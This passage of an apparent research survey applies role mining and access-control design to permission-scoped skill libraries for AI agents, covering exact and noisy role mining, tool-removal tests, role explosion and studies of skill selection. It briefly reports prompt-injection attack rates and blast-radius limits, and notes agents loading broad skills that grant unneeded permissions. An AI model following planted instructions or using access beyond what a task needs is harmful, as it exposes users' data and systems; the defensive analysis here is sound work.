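The mailbox example needs only steps 1, 2 and 5. The link between "summarise an attachment" and M belongs to only one maximal biclique, which joins four tasks to M and A, so the algorithm can set aside the other seven links in it. Starting from the link between "reply" and D sets aside three more, and starting from the link between "move a meeting" and C sets aside another five. This leaves three of the original 18 links, the same three used to prove the minimum. In step 5, the links from "reply" to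 M and A can go into either of two skills, which gives either the library with {D,S} or the one with {M,A,D,S}.

The reduction in steps 1 and 2 found the minimum number of roles by itself for seven of Ene and colleagues' nine practical datasets and left small remainders for the other two. A faster approximate method averaged 2% more roles than the minimum and never exceeded it by more than 12%. Tripunitara reran the reduction on the largest dataset he could obtain, which had 185,294 links. After about 12 minutes, only 97 links remained. The minimum for that dataset was 398 roles.

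Tripunitara tried 37 newer, harder benchmarks, mostly generated from existing role policies with a known number of roles, and found the exact minimum number of roles for 22. This minimum usually equalled the known number and was otherwise one lower. The other 15 had too many maximal bicliques to list. In one case the reduction left 2,603 links, but they formed more than 45 million maximal bicliques. For these 15 he used a method that adopts large bicliques as roles early on. It came within 13% of the known number of roles on at least 12 of them and beat Ene and colleagues' fast method on all but one. However, some runs took most of a day or longer, while the fast method took at most a few minutes.

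A table for a few hundred agent tasks would be small by these standards. A designer can probably compute the smallest exact library, or something close to it, although even small tables can be hard to solve, as in the case with 2,603 links. The computation only has to run when the library changes, so a few hours would usually be acceptable.

### Adding permissions or losing them

A designer may prefer a slightly inexact library with fewer skills. Crampton, Eiben and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining*, pointed out that the minimal-noise variant of role mining treats two kinds of error as equal: giving a user a permission they did not have, which is a security problem, and removing one they did have, which may stop them doing their job. Security-aware mining allows only removals, and availability-aware mining allows only additions.

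Suppose the mailbox assistant may have only two skills. An availability-aware designer can choose {M,A,D,S} and {C,E}. Every task still works, but summarising an attachment and copying a schedule each come with unneeded permission to save drafts (D) and send mail (S), making four excess permissions in total. A security-aware designer can choose {M,A} and {C,E}. No task gets an extra permission, but the assistant can't finish replying to a message or arranging a meeting, because both need D and S. Each library differs from the table in four entries, and no two-skill library does better under either rule.

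A least-privilege choice must be a skill with enough permissions for the task, so a library that loses permissions has no such choice for the affected tasks. Such a library may still be the better design if the agent can ask a person for the missing permission. Asking before each email is reasonable if sending is rare and risky, but requests for a permission that most tasks use would soon become a nuisance.

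Crampton and colleagues' general version lets the designer mark each entry of the table as fixed or changeable, so a designer could forbid any new access to "send" but tolerate extra access to "read the calendar". They also proposed computing the whole trade-off between the number of roles and the number of errors. If every mailbox task has to work, one skill gives an excess of 12, two give 4 and three give 0, so adding the second skill removes most of the excess.

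They show theoretically that the running time grows steeply only with the number of roles and the number of errors allowed, and more slowly with the size of the table. In tests on three real authorisation policies, a commercial solver often found a provably best solution when either number was small.

### Held, used and needed

In an organisation, the table records the permissions people hold, which may be more than they need. Roeckle and colleagues noted that long-serving Siemens employees could accumulate access rights as their assignments changed. An exact factoring of the table builds those leftover rights into official roles.

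Vaidya and colleagues gave a small example of the damage. Two roles exactly describe the correct permissions of four users. Administrators then mistakenly add three permissions and remove one, so an exact description takes three roles. The extra role includes a permission that none of the four users should have, so everyone who later receives the role will get that permission too.

They called wrongly added permissions additive noise and wrongly missing ones subtractive noise. Additive noise is probably more common, because people complain when they lack a permission they need but may never notice one they don't need. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the role that covers the most uncovered permissions, and stops when the number left is no larger than δ. Because it never adds a permission that is absent from the table, it can leave out additive noise but cannot repair subtractive noise. It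 worked best when δ matched the actual amount of noise, which a designer rarely knows.

A new agent has no history of assigned permissions. The closest equivalent is a log of its tool calls, which records what it used. Used permissions are usually closer than assigned ones to what the agent needed, but they can still differ from it. An agent might open the calendar while summarising an attachment and find nothing relevant, and a miner would add C to the requirement set. The log also omits permissions for situations that have not come up yet, such as a reply that has to quote an earlier attachment. *Deriving Process-Related RBAC Models from Process Execution Histories* (Baumgrass, Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck, 2012) treats roles mined from such logs as candidates for an expert to correct.

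Even a perfect log covers only past tasks. A library fits a new task exactly only if the task's requirement set is a union of the library's skills. The three skills {M,A}, {D,S} and {C,E} have seven such unions, out of 63 possible requirement sets. The library {M,A}, {M,A,D,S}, {C,E} has only five, which match the five tasks it was built for. A sixth task, "write a new message", needs {D,S}. The first library fits it exactly, while the second would also let the agent read the whole mailbox. The two libraries tied on the number of skills and the number of assignments for the original five tasks, so the designer could not have seen this difference from either measure.

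Frank, Buhmann and Basin (2018), in *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models*, argued that, for this reason, minimising roles or errors is the wrong goal. They held that a miner should infer the roles that most likely produced the table, while allowing for exceptions that no role explains. Their main model assumes that each permission a user holds comes either from the user's roles or from random noise. It estimates the roles and the amount of noise together, so the designer doesn't have to supply δ. The method chooses the number of roles by testing how well different numbers of roles predict unseen data.

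They tested the roles on new users in a similar way. They mined roles from 80% of the users in a dataset, gave each remaining user the roles of the most similar user in the first group, and counted the wrong entries. On a dataset of firewall rules with 325 users and 590 permissions, the main model got 3.4% of the entries wrong, compared with 19.5% for a greedy method that tries to match the table as closely as possible. On another dataset, with 3,477 users, the two methods had nearly the same error, about 1%.

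These percentages should be compared with a baseline, because most entries in such tables are 0. According to Tripunitara's counts, users in the firewall dataset hold about 19% of the possible permissions, so predicting that new users hold none would have done about as well as the greedy method. In the dataset with 3,477 users, they hold about 1.9%, so at an error rate of 1% the number of wrong entries is more than half the number of permissions held. The probabilistic model did much better on some data, but a low error rate does not show that its roles would suit new users.

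The model also estimates how likely each permission is to be correct, so a reviewer can start with the most doubtful ones. Frank and colleagues stressed that an exception may be legitimate, and that the table alone cannot show whether it is. Unnecessary access is harder to detect when it is consistent. If an agent opens the calendar every time it summarises an attachment, calendar access will look like a normal part of the task however good the statistics are. To find out whether the agent needs that access, someone has to remove it and see whether the agent can still do the task.

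Mined roles also tend to be odd collections of permissions that are hard to name. This is a particular problem for skills because the model chooses them by description. *Mining roles with semantic meanings* (2008) partly addresses this with a method that, when the records include user attributes, creates roles that can be explained by those attributes. The equivalent for skills would be to group tasks by properties that fit in a short description.

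### Removing tools to see what breaks

Coyne's last step was to simulate the work with the candidate roles. That is slow and awkward with employees, but an agent can repeat a task many times in a sandbox, a test environment that resets after each run. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses such repeated runs to mine roles for agents. It removes tools from an agent and checks whether the agent can still finish the task. A PRISM role is the set of tools that an agent may call for one class of tasks, so it corresponds to the grant set of a skill.

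PRISM defines a tool's necessity as the drop in the agent's probability of success when it loses that tool, given the other tools available. In one test case, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93% to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files, and to 8% without the tool for creating issues. Removing the command-line tool made no measurable difference, although the assistant had called it in 31% of runs with full access. The assistant read copies of the logs through the cloud tool instead. A role miner working from call records would have kept the command line, which is one of the most powerful tools an agent can have.

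Testing every combination of 47 tools would take more than 100 trillion runs. PRISM instead makes 512 runs per benchmark and trains a model to predict success for the combinations it has not tried. It concentrates on combinations where the prediction is uncertain, where risky tools are present and where few tools remain. Testing small combinations matters because tools can replace each other. If an agent can use either a colleague's calendar or her messages to learn whether she is free, it will succeed when one of them is removed, but not when both are.

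PRISM then groups similar runs into roles. More roles mean fewer failures and less unnecessary access, but each additional role helps less. PRISM stops adding roles where the curve of failures against the number of roles bends most sharply. A separate classifier assigns each new task to a role using only the task description. When the classifier's confidence is low, the agent gets only the tools that the two most likely roles share and must ask the user for the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

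PRISM's last stage limits what an attacker can reach by planting instructions in something the agent reads. It searches for sets of tools that keep the predicted success rate above a threshold while limiting the blast radius. The blast radius is the share of all high-risk tools that the attacker could reach from the worst starting point by feeding one tool's output into another. Administrators can choose from several different sets for each role.

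Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks. The table shows some of their results. The two role miners worked from records of the agent's calls. Progent, a policy-enforcement system, used policies that the researchers wrote by hand for each class of task.

| Method | Task success | Number of roles | Tools per role or session | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
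| All tools | 79.4% | 1 | 45.7 | 100% |
| Basic role mining | 64.2% | 18.3 | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| Noise-tolerant role mining | 67.8% | 15.6 | 19.0 | 61.7% |
| Progent | 76.3% | none | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM, frequency of use instead of removal tests | 69.5% | 10.8 | not reported | 31.2% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 6.7 | 9.9 | 15.9% |

PRISM cut the number of tools by 78%. Task success fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The last two rows are the most informative for premise 1 because they differ only in how tools were judged. Judging tools by how often the agent used them, instead of by the effect of removing them, lowered task success by almost nine points and doubled the blast radius. The usage-based method kept risky tools that the agent didn't need and dropped others that it did. In 486 attempted attacks from one of the benchmarks, the agent carried out at least one high-risk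 action in 6.1% with PRISM, 20.5% with Progent and 58.2% with all its tools.

These results do not show that each task had an exact fit. A role still had about ten tools and served many tasks, and Luo and colleagues did not report how many of those tools each task did not need. PRISM also accepts some predicted failures in exchange for smaller roles, so it is closer to approximate role mining than to the basic problem. Its permissions are whole tools, so a test that removes "read file" can show that the agent needs to read files, but not which ones.

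PRISM's predictions of necessity were right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, but 81.4% when only 20% to 40% of the tools remained. Accuracy matters more in the second case because it is closer to the size of the final roles. PRISM also assumes that adding tools never makes a task harder, though Luo and colleagues acknowledged that extra tools sometimes lower the success rate by giving the agent more ways to go wrong.

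Which tools are necessary also depends on the model. The four models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Their success rates were similar, but a much stronger model might do without a tool that they needed, or rely on one that they could not use well. A designer who changes the model should therefore repeat the tests.

Luo and colleagues warned that their simulated environments return a narrower range of results than real systems do. A tool that handles a rare error may look unnecessary because the error never occurs in the sandbox. Similarly, if new kinds of tasks appear and nobody updates the roles, more tasks fail and the agent asks for extra permissions more often. Removal tests can therefore correct the permissions for a given scenario, but the designer still has to list the scenarios, as in the top-down method.

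## Role explosion and its remedies

The mailbox example has only one mailbox and one calendar. An organisation with many customers, branches or systems also has to decide which of them each role can reach, and it may end up with a separate role for each combination of duties and access. Role explosion occurs when roles become so numerous that they are as hard to manage as the permissions they replaced.

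### How roles and skills multiply

The number of roles can grow exponentially when a designer makes one for each combination of function, resource and circumstance. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) puts the worst case at 2ⁿ roles for n yes-or-no conditions, so ten conditions could require 1,024 roles.

Skills can multiply in the same way. Suppose an agent maintains software for 12 customer accounts, each with a development, a test and a production environment. Its four skills read logs, restart a service, change settings and deploy a release. The designer could confine each task to one account and one environment by writing a separate skill for every combination, which would take 4 × 12 × 3 = 144 skills. A thirteenth account would add 12 more. At about 100 tokens for each name and description, the catalogue that the model reads at the start of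 a session would grow from 400 tokens to 14,400.

These 144 skills contain only four procedures. Restarting a service for account 7 in test differs from restarting one for account 8 in production only in the account and the environment. If the host fixes those two values when it loads the skill, the library can stay at four skills.

### What organisations found

Multiplying the options for each part of a role gives the maximum number of roles, but a real system can use far fewer. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes a system that Dresdner Bank had run since 1990. Each role combined one of 65 official positions, such as clerk or group manager, with one of 368 job functions, such as financial analyst. That allows 23,920 roles, but the bank used about 1,300 for some 40,000 users. Many combinations, such as a secretary who sits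 on the board, never occurred.

The bank also kept branches out of its role definitions. When a financial adviser opened a client's records, the system checked the adviser's branch separately and blocked access to accounts held at other branches. The bank had 1,459 branches, so defining every role separately for each branch could have produced almost 1.9 million roles.

Elliott (2018), in *ORGODEX*, a doctoral thesis, found much higher ratios of roles to users in two Canadian cases.

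| System | Users | Roles | Roles per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresdner Bank, 2001 | 40,000 | 1,300 | 3 |
| Government application, 2005 | 271 | 348 | 128 |
| Government application, 2008 | 379 | 563 | 149 |
| University, 2015 | 351 | 558 | 159 |

The thesis builds on *Role Explosion* (Elliott and Knight, 2010), which blamed the lack of success of earlier role administration models on misconceptions in them. Elliott names two symptoms of role explosion: the number of roles approaches or exceeds the number of users, and employees need several applications, each with its own roles. For example, one administration officer needed seven applications and 13 roles. Elliott regards this growth as normal in large organisations with specialised staff, not as a sign of bad design.

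The ratios are hard to compare because the university recorded both jobs, such as "Departmental Chair", and tasks, such as "Approve Grades", as roles, while the bank recorded only jobs and listed access rights separately. A small university can easily have more kinds of task than employees, so a ratio above one does not prove that its roles are hard to manage. The ratio means even less for agents, since a single agent may use the whole library. Comparing the number of skills with the number of kinds of task would be more informative.

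*Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010), a study commissioned by NIST, measured the costs of introducing roles using data from more than 150 organisations. Those with over 500 employees spent an average of $241 per employee, usually over about 18 months. The largest expense was defining the roles and matching people and permissions to them. In return, the time spent maintaining access policy fell from 3.9 to 2.7 hours per employee per year, and the time needed to give existing permissions to a new user fell from 12.4 to 6.9 minutes.

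One organisation had created so many roles that assigning and maintaining them became an unexpected burden. It was probably an exception, as 84% of adopters said roles had made upkeep more efficient. But O'Connor and Loomis also learned from interviews that even the most thorough projects left some permissions outside roles, because defining and maintaining roles for them would have cost too much. Some projects in the early 2000s failed because they tried to cover every system at once.

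### Role hierarchies

In a role hierarchy, a senior role inherits all the permissions of a junior one, so the designer lists only what the senior role adds. Schaad and colleagues showed how this could work at the bank. A financial analyst with the rank of clerk had 16 access rights across three applications. A group manager in the same function had the same 16 plus six more. Listing both roles in full takes 38 entries, while inheritance reduces this to 22.

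A role hierarchy shortens role definitions but does not reduce the number of roles, so it would not shrink the library of 144 skills. It could save some repetition if the 36 versions of "restart a service" inherited their common permissions from one parent.

However, a senior role must inherit everything from the junior role. If clerks later need a right that group managers should not have, the designer cannot deny it to the managers alone, because in the standard model the denial also passes down to the clerks. Designers usually work around this by putting the right in a private role that the senior role does not inherit, but this adds a role.

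Inheritance can also undo a separation of duties. In an example from Schaad and colleagues, a software project manager who inherits the senior programmer's access to the code might ship it before the programmer considers it ready. The bank's system had no inheritance, and Schaad and colleagues did not know enough about the bank's work to say whether it should.

Skills have the same problem if their hierarchy follows seniority instead of what tasks need. A general "maintain software" skill that inherited all four maintenance skills would let an agent deploy a release when it only needed to read a log. But if every deployment includes a restart, a "deploy" skill can inherit from "restart a service" without granting unneeded permissions.

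### Parameterised roles and skills

A parameterised role has blanks that the system fills in for each use, such as the name of a branch or a patient. Adams, in *A Service-Centric Approach to a Parameterized RBAC Service*, argues that this reduces the number of roles because one role can give different access depending on the values filled in. *Access Control for Hierarchical Joint-Tenancy* makes the same argument for "some situations", but adds that someone then has to manage the parameters as well as the roles. Dresdner Bank's branch check worked much like a parameterised role. At the university that Elliott studied, all departmental chairs shared the task of approving grades, but each could see only a limited list of courses.

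For the maintenance agent, a parameterised skill could work as follows.

1. A support ticket asks for a restart of the billing service for account 7 in test.
2. The host reads the account and environment from the ticket, or asks the user to confirm them.
3. The host loads "restart a service" with those two values and obtains a credential that works only there.
4. If the agent tries to reach any other account or environment, the host or the service refuses the call.

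The grant set now depends on the skill and the two values, as in P(restart, 7, test). Four skills and 36 pairs of values give 144 possible grant sets. Every task that had an exact fit in the library of 144 skills still has one.

The host must fix the values when the skill loads. If the agent could name the account in each call, a single loaded skill would grant access to all 36 pairs. Fixing the values achieves little if the model can reload the skill with any others, so they must come from the ticket or the user, or at least be checked against one of them.

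Suppose a task requires the agent to compare account 7's test logs with account 8's production logs. The host should load "read logs" twice, once for each pair of account and environment. If it instead kept separate lists of permitted accounts and environments, the agent could also read account 7's production logs and account 8's test logs, which the task doesn't require.

Parameters have their own drawbacks. The organisation has to keep an accurate list of accounts and environments, and the service must offer credentials limited to one pair. An error in the code that checks the values could expose all 36 pairs, while an error in one of 144 separate skills might expose only one. Parameters also handle differences in procedure poorly. If a production deployment needs a backup and a second person's approval, making it a fifth skill is simpler than adding conditions to the existing one.

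### Combining roles with attributes

Attribute-based access control decides each request by applying rules to attributes, which are facts about the user, the resource or the circumstances, such as a person's job or the time of day. For example, a bank might allow tellers access only between 7:30 am and 5 pm. According to Kuhn and colleagues, such rules are easy to set up but hard to review. To find out what one employee can do, an auditor may have to run a large set of rules in the same order as the system. Roles, by contrast, can take months to design but make each person's permissions easy to see.

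Kuhn and colleagues described three ways to combine the two.

| Method | How it works | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic roles | Attributes determine which role a user has | A reviewer must also check the rules that select the role |
| Attribute-centric | The role is one attribute among many and carries no permissions itself | Administration quickly becomes complicated as attributes are added |
| Role-centric | The role sets the maximum permissions, and attributes can only remove some | No rule can grant a permission that the role lacks |

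In the role-centric method, the user gets the permissions that appear in both the role and the applicable rules. Kuhn and colleagues describe a system with ten yes-or-no attributes. Four, such as position and office location, rarely change, and the other six change often. Building roles from the first four and rules from the other six takes at most 16 roles and 64 rules, instead of up to 1,024 roles or 1,024 rules.

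This saving depends on each rule applying in the same way to every role. If working at night restricted tellers differently from auditors, the designer would need separate rules for each. In the worst case, 16 roles with 64 rules each would bring the total back to 1,024. Elliott notes that the 2012 revision of the US standard for role-based access control added a way to use attributes in access decisions.

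The role-centric method would suit skills well because a reviewer could see a skill's maximum permissions without working through the rules. During a release freeze, for instance, one rule could remove production deployment rights from every skill that has them, so nobody would have to write a "freeze" version of each skill. The agent would then have no skill sufficient to deploy to production and would have to wait or ask a person. Dynamic roles are closer to a host that decides which skills to show the model for each task.

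### Accepting some excess

The last remedy is to leave some roles broader than they need to be. Dresdner Bank did this when an employee covered for a sick colleague. The system could not delegate part of a role, so the substitute received all of the colleague's role. Users also could not activate roles one at a time, so the substitute held the rights of both roles at once.

If the maintenance agent's host cannot support parameters, the agent's designer must decide which distinctions are worth separate skills. The table shows what each library would let the agent reach during a task that needs one account in the test environment.

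| Library | Skills | Account and environment pairs within reach | Production environments within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 4 | 36 | 12 |
| Production separate from the rest | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| One set of skills per account | 48 | 3 | 1 |
| One set per account and environment | 144 | 1 | 0 |
| Parameterised | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Separating only production from testing takes eight skills and keeps every test task away from live systems. Dividing by account takes six times as many skills and grants far fewer unneeded permissions, but a mistake during a test could still affect a customer's live system. The eight-skill library is better if the main danger is an accidental change to production, but dividing by account matters more if the accounts belong to competitors who must not see each other's data.

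A designer can also leave rare permissions out of the library. Open Measure's *Role Explosion (Dictionary Entry)* quotes advice that access needed by only one person may not belong in a role. The same could apply to a permission needed for only one task a year, such as deleting an account.

### Which costs carry over to skills

Organisations pay to assign roles when people join, move or leave. An agent needs no yearly re-assignment because the model chooses its skills afresh for each task, but this removes only part of the cost, since skill libraries still need the kind of work that goes into maintaining an access policy. O'Connor and Loomis estimated that roles saved a financial firm $143 per employee per year compared with older methods. Easier upkeep of the access policy accounted for $111 of this, shorter waits for access for $30, and faster work by the administrators who assign permissions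 for only $2.

Each skill needs a description that distinguishes it from the others. In the library of 144, "restart a service for account 7 in test" has 35 near-copies, which may make it harder for the model to choose correctly. Each skill also needs an owner to keep it up to date. If the restart procedure changes, the owner has to correct 36 skills instead of one.

Security review could be the largest part of the work. A reviewer has to read the instructions and scripts as well as the declared tools, because the declarations are often incomplete. If each review took half an hour, 144 skills would take 72 hours and four would take two, plus the time to check the code that fixes the parameters. The organisation would have to repeat at least part of this work whenever a skill or its scripts changed.

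### Libraries managed by software

Software could do much of this upkeep. Dresdner Bank updated its access system every night from the personnel database, so a person's role assignments ended when they left. A similar program could create 12 skills from templates when the maintenance company gains a customer and delete them when the customer leaves. The host could then filter the catalogue by account and environment, leaving the model only four skills to choose from for any task. A reviewer could read the four templates and let a program confirm that the copies differ only in those two values.

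With all of this in place, a library of 144 skills would be little harder to manage than one with four parameterised skills. When skills follow a regular pattern, there is therefore a strong case that explosion matters less for machine-managed libraries.

The case is weaker when agents write new skills as they work. An agent that writes a skill for each unfamiliar request may produce many near-duplicates, with no common template to review. It could create disorder much faster than the administrator in Open Measure's illustration of role explosion, who creates every role a manager asks for without checking how it fits the existing ones. His successor decides to start over.

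People also remain responsible for what agents can reach, so they need to understand the library. Some organisations that O'Connor and Loomis surveyed valued roles because the managers who approve access could understand them, unlike the technical names of permissions. Mined roles are often harder to understand. Any role can also accumulate unnecessary permissions if nobody removes them. Removal tests like those of Luo and colleagues could find such permissions in skills, but someone would have to repeat the tests as the library grows.

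Fewer roles do not always make review easier. O'Connor and Loomis gave the example of a clerk and a loan officer who need the same permissions. One shared role would be enough to control access, but a manager who saw a clerk listed as a loan officer would think it was a mistake. For the same reason, it can be worth keeping two skills separate even when their permissions are identical.

The effort needed to review a skill library depends mainly on how many different procedures and sets of permissions the reviewer has to understand. The maintenance agent has four procedures, whether the library stores them in four files or 144. But if people edit individual copies by hand, a reviewer has to read each copy.

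## Finding the right skill in a larger library

Dividing a library more finely can give the agent a better choice, but the agent still has to find it (premise 3). Finer division makes this harder because the library has more entries, more of them resemble each other, and more tasks need several skills at once. For example, splitting the calendar skill {C,E} into "read calendar" and "edit calendar" increases the mailbox library from three skills to four. The two new skills have similar descriptions, and moving a meeting now takes both.

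In 2026, several research groups tested how models choose among skills. The skills they used are mostly instructions for doing a task well, not bundles of permissions, so the results are only indirectly relevant to least privilege.

### More entries

In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) built 200 artificial skills in eight domains, such as mathematics and translation. Each domain had five subtypes, and each subtype had five skills of varying specificity. A typical entry was "Calculate Sum: Calculate the sum of the given numbers". For each test, Li put between 5 and 200 of these skills in a library, wrote requests that each matched one skill, and told GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to reply with only that skill's identifier.

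Accuracy stayed above 95% with up to 20 skills, fell fastest between about 50 and 100, and was only about 20% at 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a very small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ controls how quickly it falls. For both models γ was about 1.7, and Li put κ at around 90. With those values and α = 1, the curve gives 93% at 20 skills, 73% at 50, 46% at 100 and 20% at 200. The curve has no sudden break, although Li called the decline a phase transition and compared it to the limits of human working memory. The decline in Li's paper also starts earlier than the "beyond roughly 64–128 skills" given in the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), and Li tested neither of those sizes.

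The result for 200 skills may be due more to similarity among the skills than to the size of the library. The largest library contains all five skills of every subtype, so a model that always found the right subtype and then guessed within it would also score 20%.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, covering 15 models, 1,141 real skills and more than three million decisions. They found that accuracy falls with the logarithm of library size, so each doubling of the library lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Both papers report that their curves explain more than 97% of the variation. The two findings are partly compatible, because Li's curve is also nearly straight on a logarithmic scale between about 40 and 160 skills.

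The two accounts imply different effects from splitting skills. If there is a threshold, adding skills barely reduces accuracy until the library approaches it. If the decline is logarithmic, splitting 10 skills into 20 reduces accuracy as much as splitting 500 into 1,000, so a split lowers accuracy even in a small library. The logarithmic account has better support because it is based on more models and on real skills.

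A larger library can also help an agent. *CaSKG* (2026) tested a retrieval method on simulated household tasks, using libraries of 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 skills. One model did best with 500 skills and the other with 1,000, probably because a larger library covers more procedures. Splitting skills for least privilege doesn't bring this benefit, because it divides existing procedures without adding new ones.

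### Similar neighbours

Li tested similarity separately from library size by giving each skill zero, one or two look-alikes. A look-alike had a similar description but did something different, such as "compute average" beside "calculate sum". With 20 distinct skills, both models chose correctly every time. When half of the 20 were look-alikes, accuracy was 18 to 30 points lower. With ten original skills and two look-alikes for each, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini scored 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three skills.

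Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, using real skills and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They used tasks from SkillsBench, which supplies skills written for each task. With only those skills available, the agent passed 51.2% of the time. They then searched a collection of 34,198 skills for ones that seemed relevant and added enough to bring the total to five. The pass rate fell to 43.5%, and the share of runs that loaded all of the task's own skills fell from 49% to 31%. Five skills is a small library, so size alone can't explain the drop. However, one of the other two models, Qwen3.5, did slightly better with the extra skills.

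Agents can choose a broad skill over narrower ones meant for the task. *More Skills, Worse Agents* (Song and Wei, 2026) describes a data-analysis task that came with four narrow skills, for cleaning data, preparing variables, detecting anomalies and analysing causes. In 37 runs, the agent first chose "senior-data-scientist", a skill from another task. Chen and colleagues call overly general skills like this "black-hole skills". In their tests, as libraries grew, errors spread from skills closely related to the right one to skills in unrelated families, and then to black-hole skills.

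This matters for a library that keeps a broad skill alongside narrow ones, as the mailbox library would if it added {C} but kept {C,E}. The broad skill's description matches more requests, so the agent may load it without considering the narrow one. The agent would then have excess permissions even if it had no preference for broad skills.

Dividing a library by permission creates similar skills. "Read calendar" and "edit calendar" concern the same resource and differ only in the verb. That may be enough when the request makes the difference clear, as in "Am I free on Friday?" and "Move Friday's meeting", but it helps less with "Sort out my Friday". Li advises skill authors to describe what is unique about each skill, so "Look up events; cannot change them" would be better than "Work with the calendar".

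A skill's author can probably add a sentence about permissions to its description, since the extra length should do little harm by itself. In another test, Li gave the model each skill's instructions as well as its description. Lengthening the instructions from about 30 tokens to 300 made no clear difference to accuracy in libraries of 10 to 150 skills.

Dividing by resource produces even closer neighbours, such as the 36 restart skills in the maintenance example. Parameterised skills avoid this problem.

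### Loading no skill at all

In Li's study, the models had to name a skill. A working agent can also start the task without loading one, and in several studies this became the most common failure as the library grew.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, used 82 SkillsBench tasks and kept each task's own skills available throughout. They added as many as 1,000 skills, sampled without regard to the task. Three models with publicly available weights, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, attempted each task three times. In a separate test, the same models chose skills from the same libraries without doing the tasks. The table gives averages over the three models.

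| Skills added | Needed skills loaded during the task | Runs that loaded no skill | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts | Needed skills chosen when choosing was the only job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% | 91.5% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% | 88.7% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% | 73.9% |

The models could still recognise most of the needed skills in a library of 1,000, but they usually failed to load them while working. Even with 1,000 added skills, only about 7% of runs loaded any skill that did not belong to the task.

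To find out why, Liu, Chen and Zhang took ten tasks with 1,000 added skills and replaced the names, descriptions and file locations of those skills with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The share of needed skills that the agent loaded rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, not far below the 73.5% it loaded with no added skills. Hiding only the descriptions worked about as well. So the length of the list was not the main problem. They suggest that each description acts as a conditional instruction ("use this when..."), and that the agent has trouble keeping track of a thousand of them while it works. This fits the behaviour, but they did not examine the models' internal processing.

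Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, found the same kind of failure in much smaller libraries. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and varied the library from one skill to 30 in Claude Code. Agents, especially those using weaker models, loaded the right skill less often when the library grew from one skill to ten, but the rate changed little from ten to 30. In most failures, the agent loaded no skill at all. The few wrong choices were mainly skills such as "software-architecture" that had broad, overlapping descriptions.

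#### Separating two causes of failure

A larger library could lower the pass rate in two ways. The agent may load the wrong skills or none, which Song and Wei call skill shadowing, or the long list may make it work less well even with the right skills, which they call context overhead. They selected 38 combinations of a task and a model in which the task's own skills raised the pass rate by at least four points. The pass rate was 8, 14 and 21 percentage points lower with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills than with a library that held only those helpful skills.

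Their method divides the runs into three groups according to what the agent loaded. The table shows the smallest and largest libraries.

| | Only helpful skills | No skill | At least one other skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful skills only: share of runs | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Helpful skills only: pass rate | 52% | 12% | none |
| 202 skills: share of runs | 52.6% | 38.5% | 8.9% |
| 202 skills: pass rate | 45% | 7% | about 9% |

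The calculation has three steps.

1. With only helpful skills, the overall pass rate is 0.88 × 0.52 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 47%.
2. Keep those shares but use the pass rates from the library of 202. The result is 0.88 × 0.45 + 0.12 × 0.07, or about 40%. The loss of 7 points is context overhead.
3. Now use the shares from the library of 202 as well. The result is about 27%. The further loss, which is 14 points before rounding, is skill shadowing.

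Song and Wei conclude that shadowing is the main problem. The 95% confidence interval for shadowing runs from 6 to 26 points, so the effect is probably real. The interval for context overhead runs from a gain of 13 points to a loss of 25, so context overhead could have no effect or a larger effect than shadowing.

The term "shadowing" is also slightly misleading, because it suggests that a wrong skill has replaced the right one. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of runs that loaded no skill rose from 19% to 66%, while only about 5% loaded a wrong one. When the other model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed to load the right skill, it did mostly load a wrong one, which happened in 14% of runs with 202 skills. But its estimated loss from shadowing was only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

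#### What a missed skill means for permissions

If an agent loads no skill, the result depends on whether the host enforces skill permissions. If it does, the agent has no permissions, so it can't do the task but also can't misuse anything. Most current hosts don't, so the agent may finish the task with the full permissions of its session, and the designer's division of the library has no effect.

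An enforcing host would also give the agent a reason to look again, because being refused when it tried to read a calendar, for example, would show it that something was missing. In the experiments, an agent that skipped a skill could carry on without it and might never notice what it had missed. None of these studies tested whether agents would respond to a refusal by finding the right skill or by loading the broadest one they could see.

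In the ten-task test, prompting the agent to think about skills before it started raised the share of needed skills it loaded from 18.6% to 44.6%. However, Han and colleagues found a drawback to loading skills more readily when they gave six models 53 tasks that resembled a skill's topic but did not need the skill. The models best at using relevant skills tended to be worst at leaving irrelevant ones alone, and Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 did most of the unnecessary loading. When skills carry permissions, each unnecessary skill can give the agent permissions the task does not need.

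### Several skills for one task

Agents often load only some of the skills a task needs. In Liu, Chen and Zhang's experiment, this happened even when the library contained only the skills the task needed.

| Skills the task came with | Share loaded, none added | Share loaded, 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|
| One | 91.9% | 38.0% |
| Two or three | 68.7% | 26.8% |
| Four or more | 58.8% | 14.8% |

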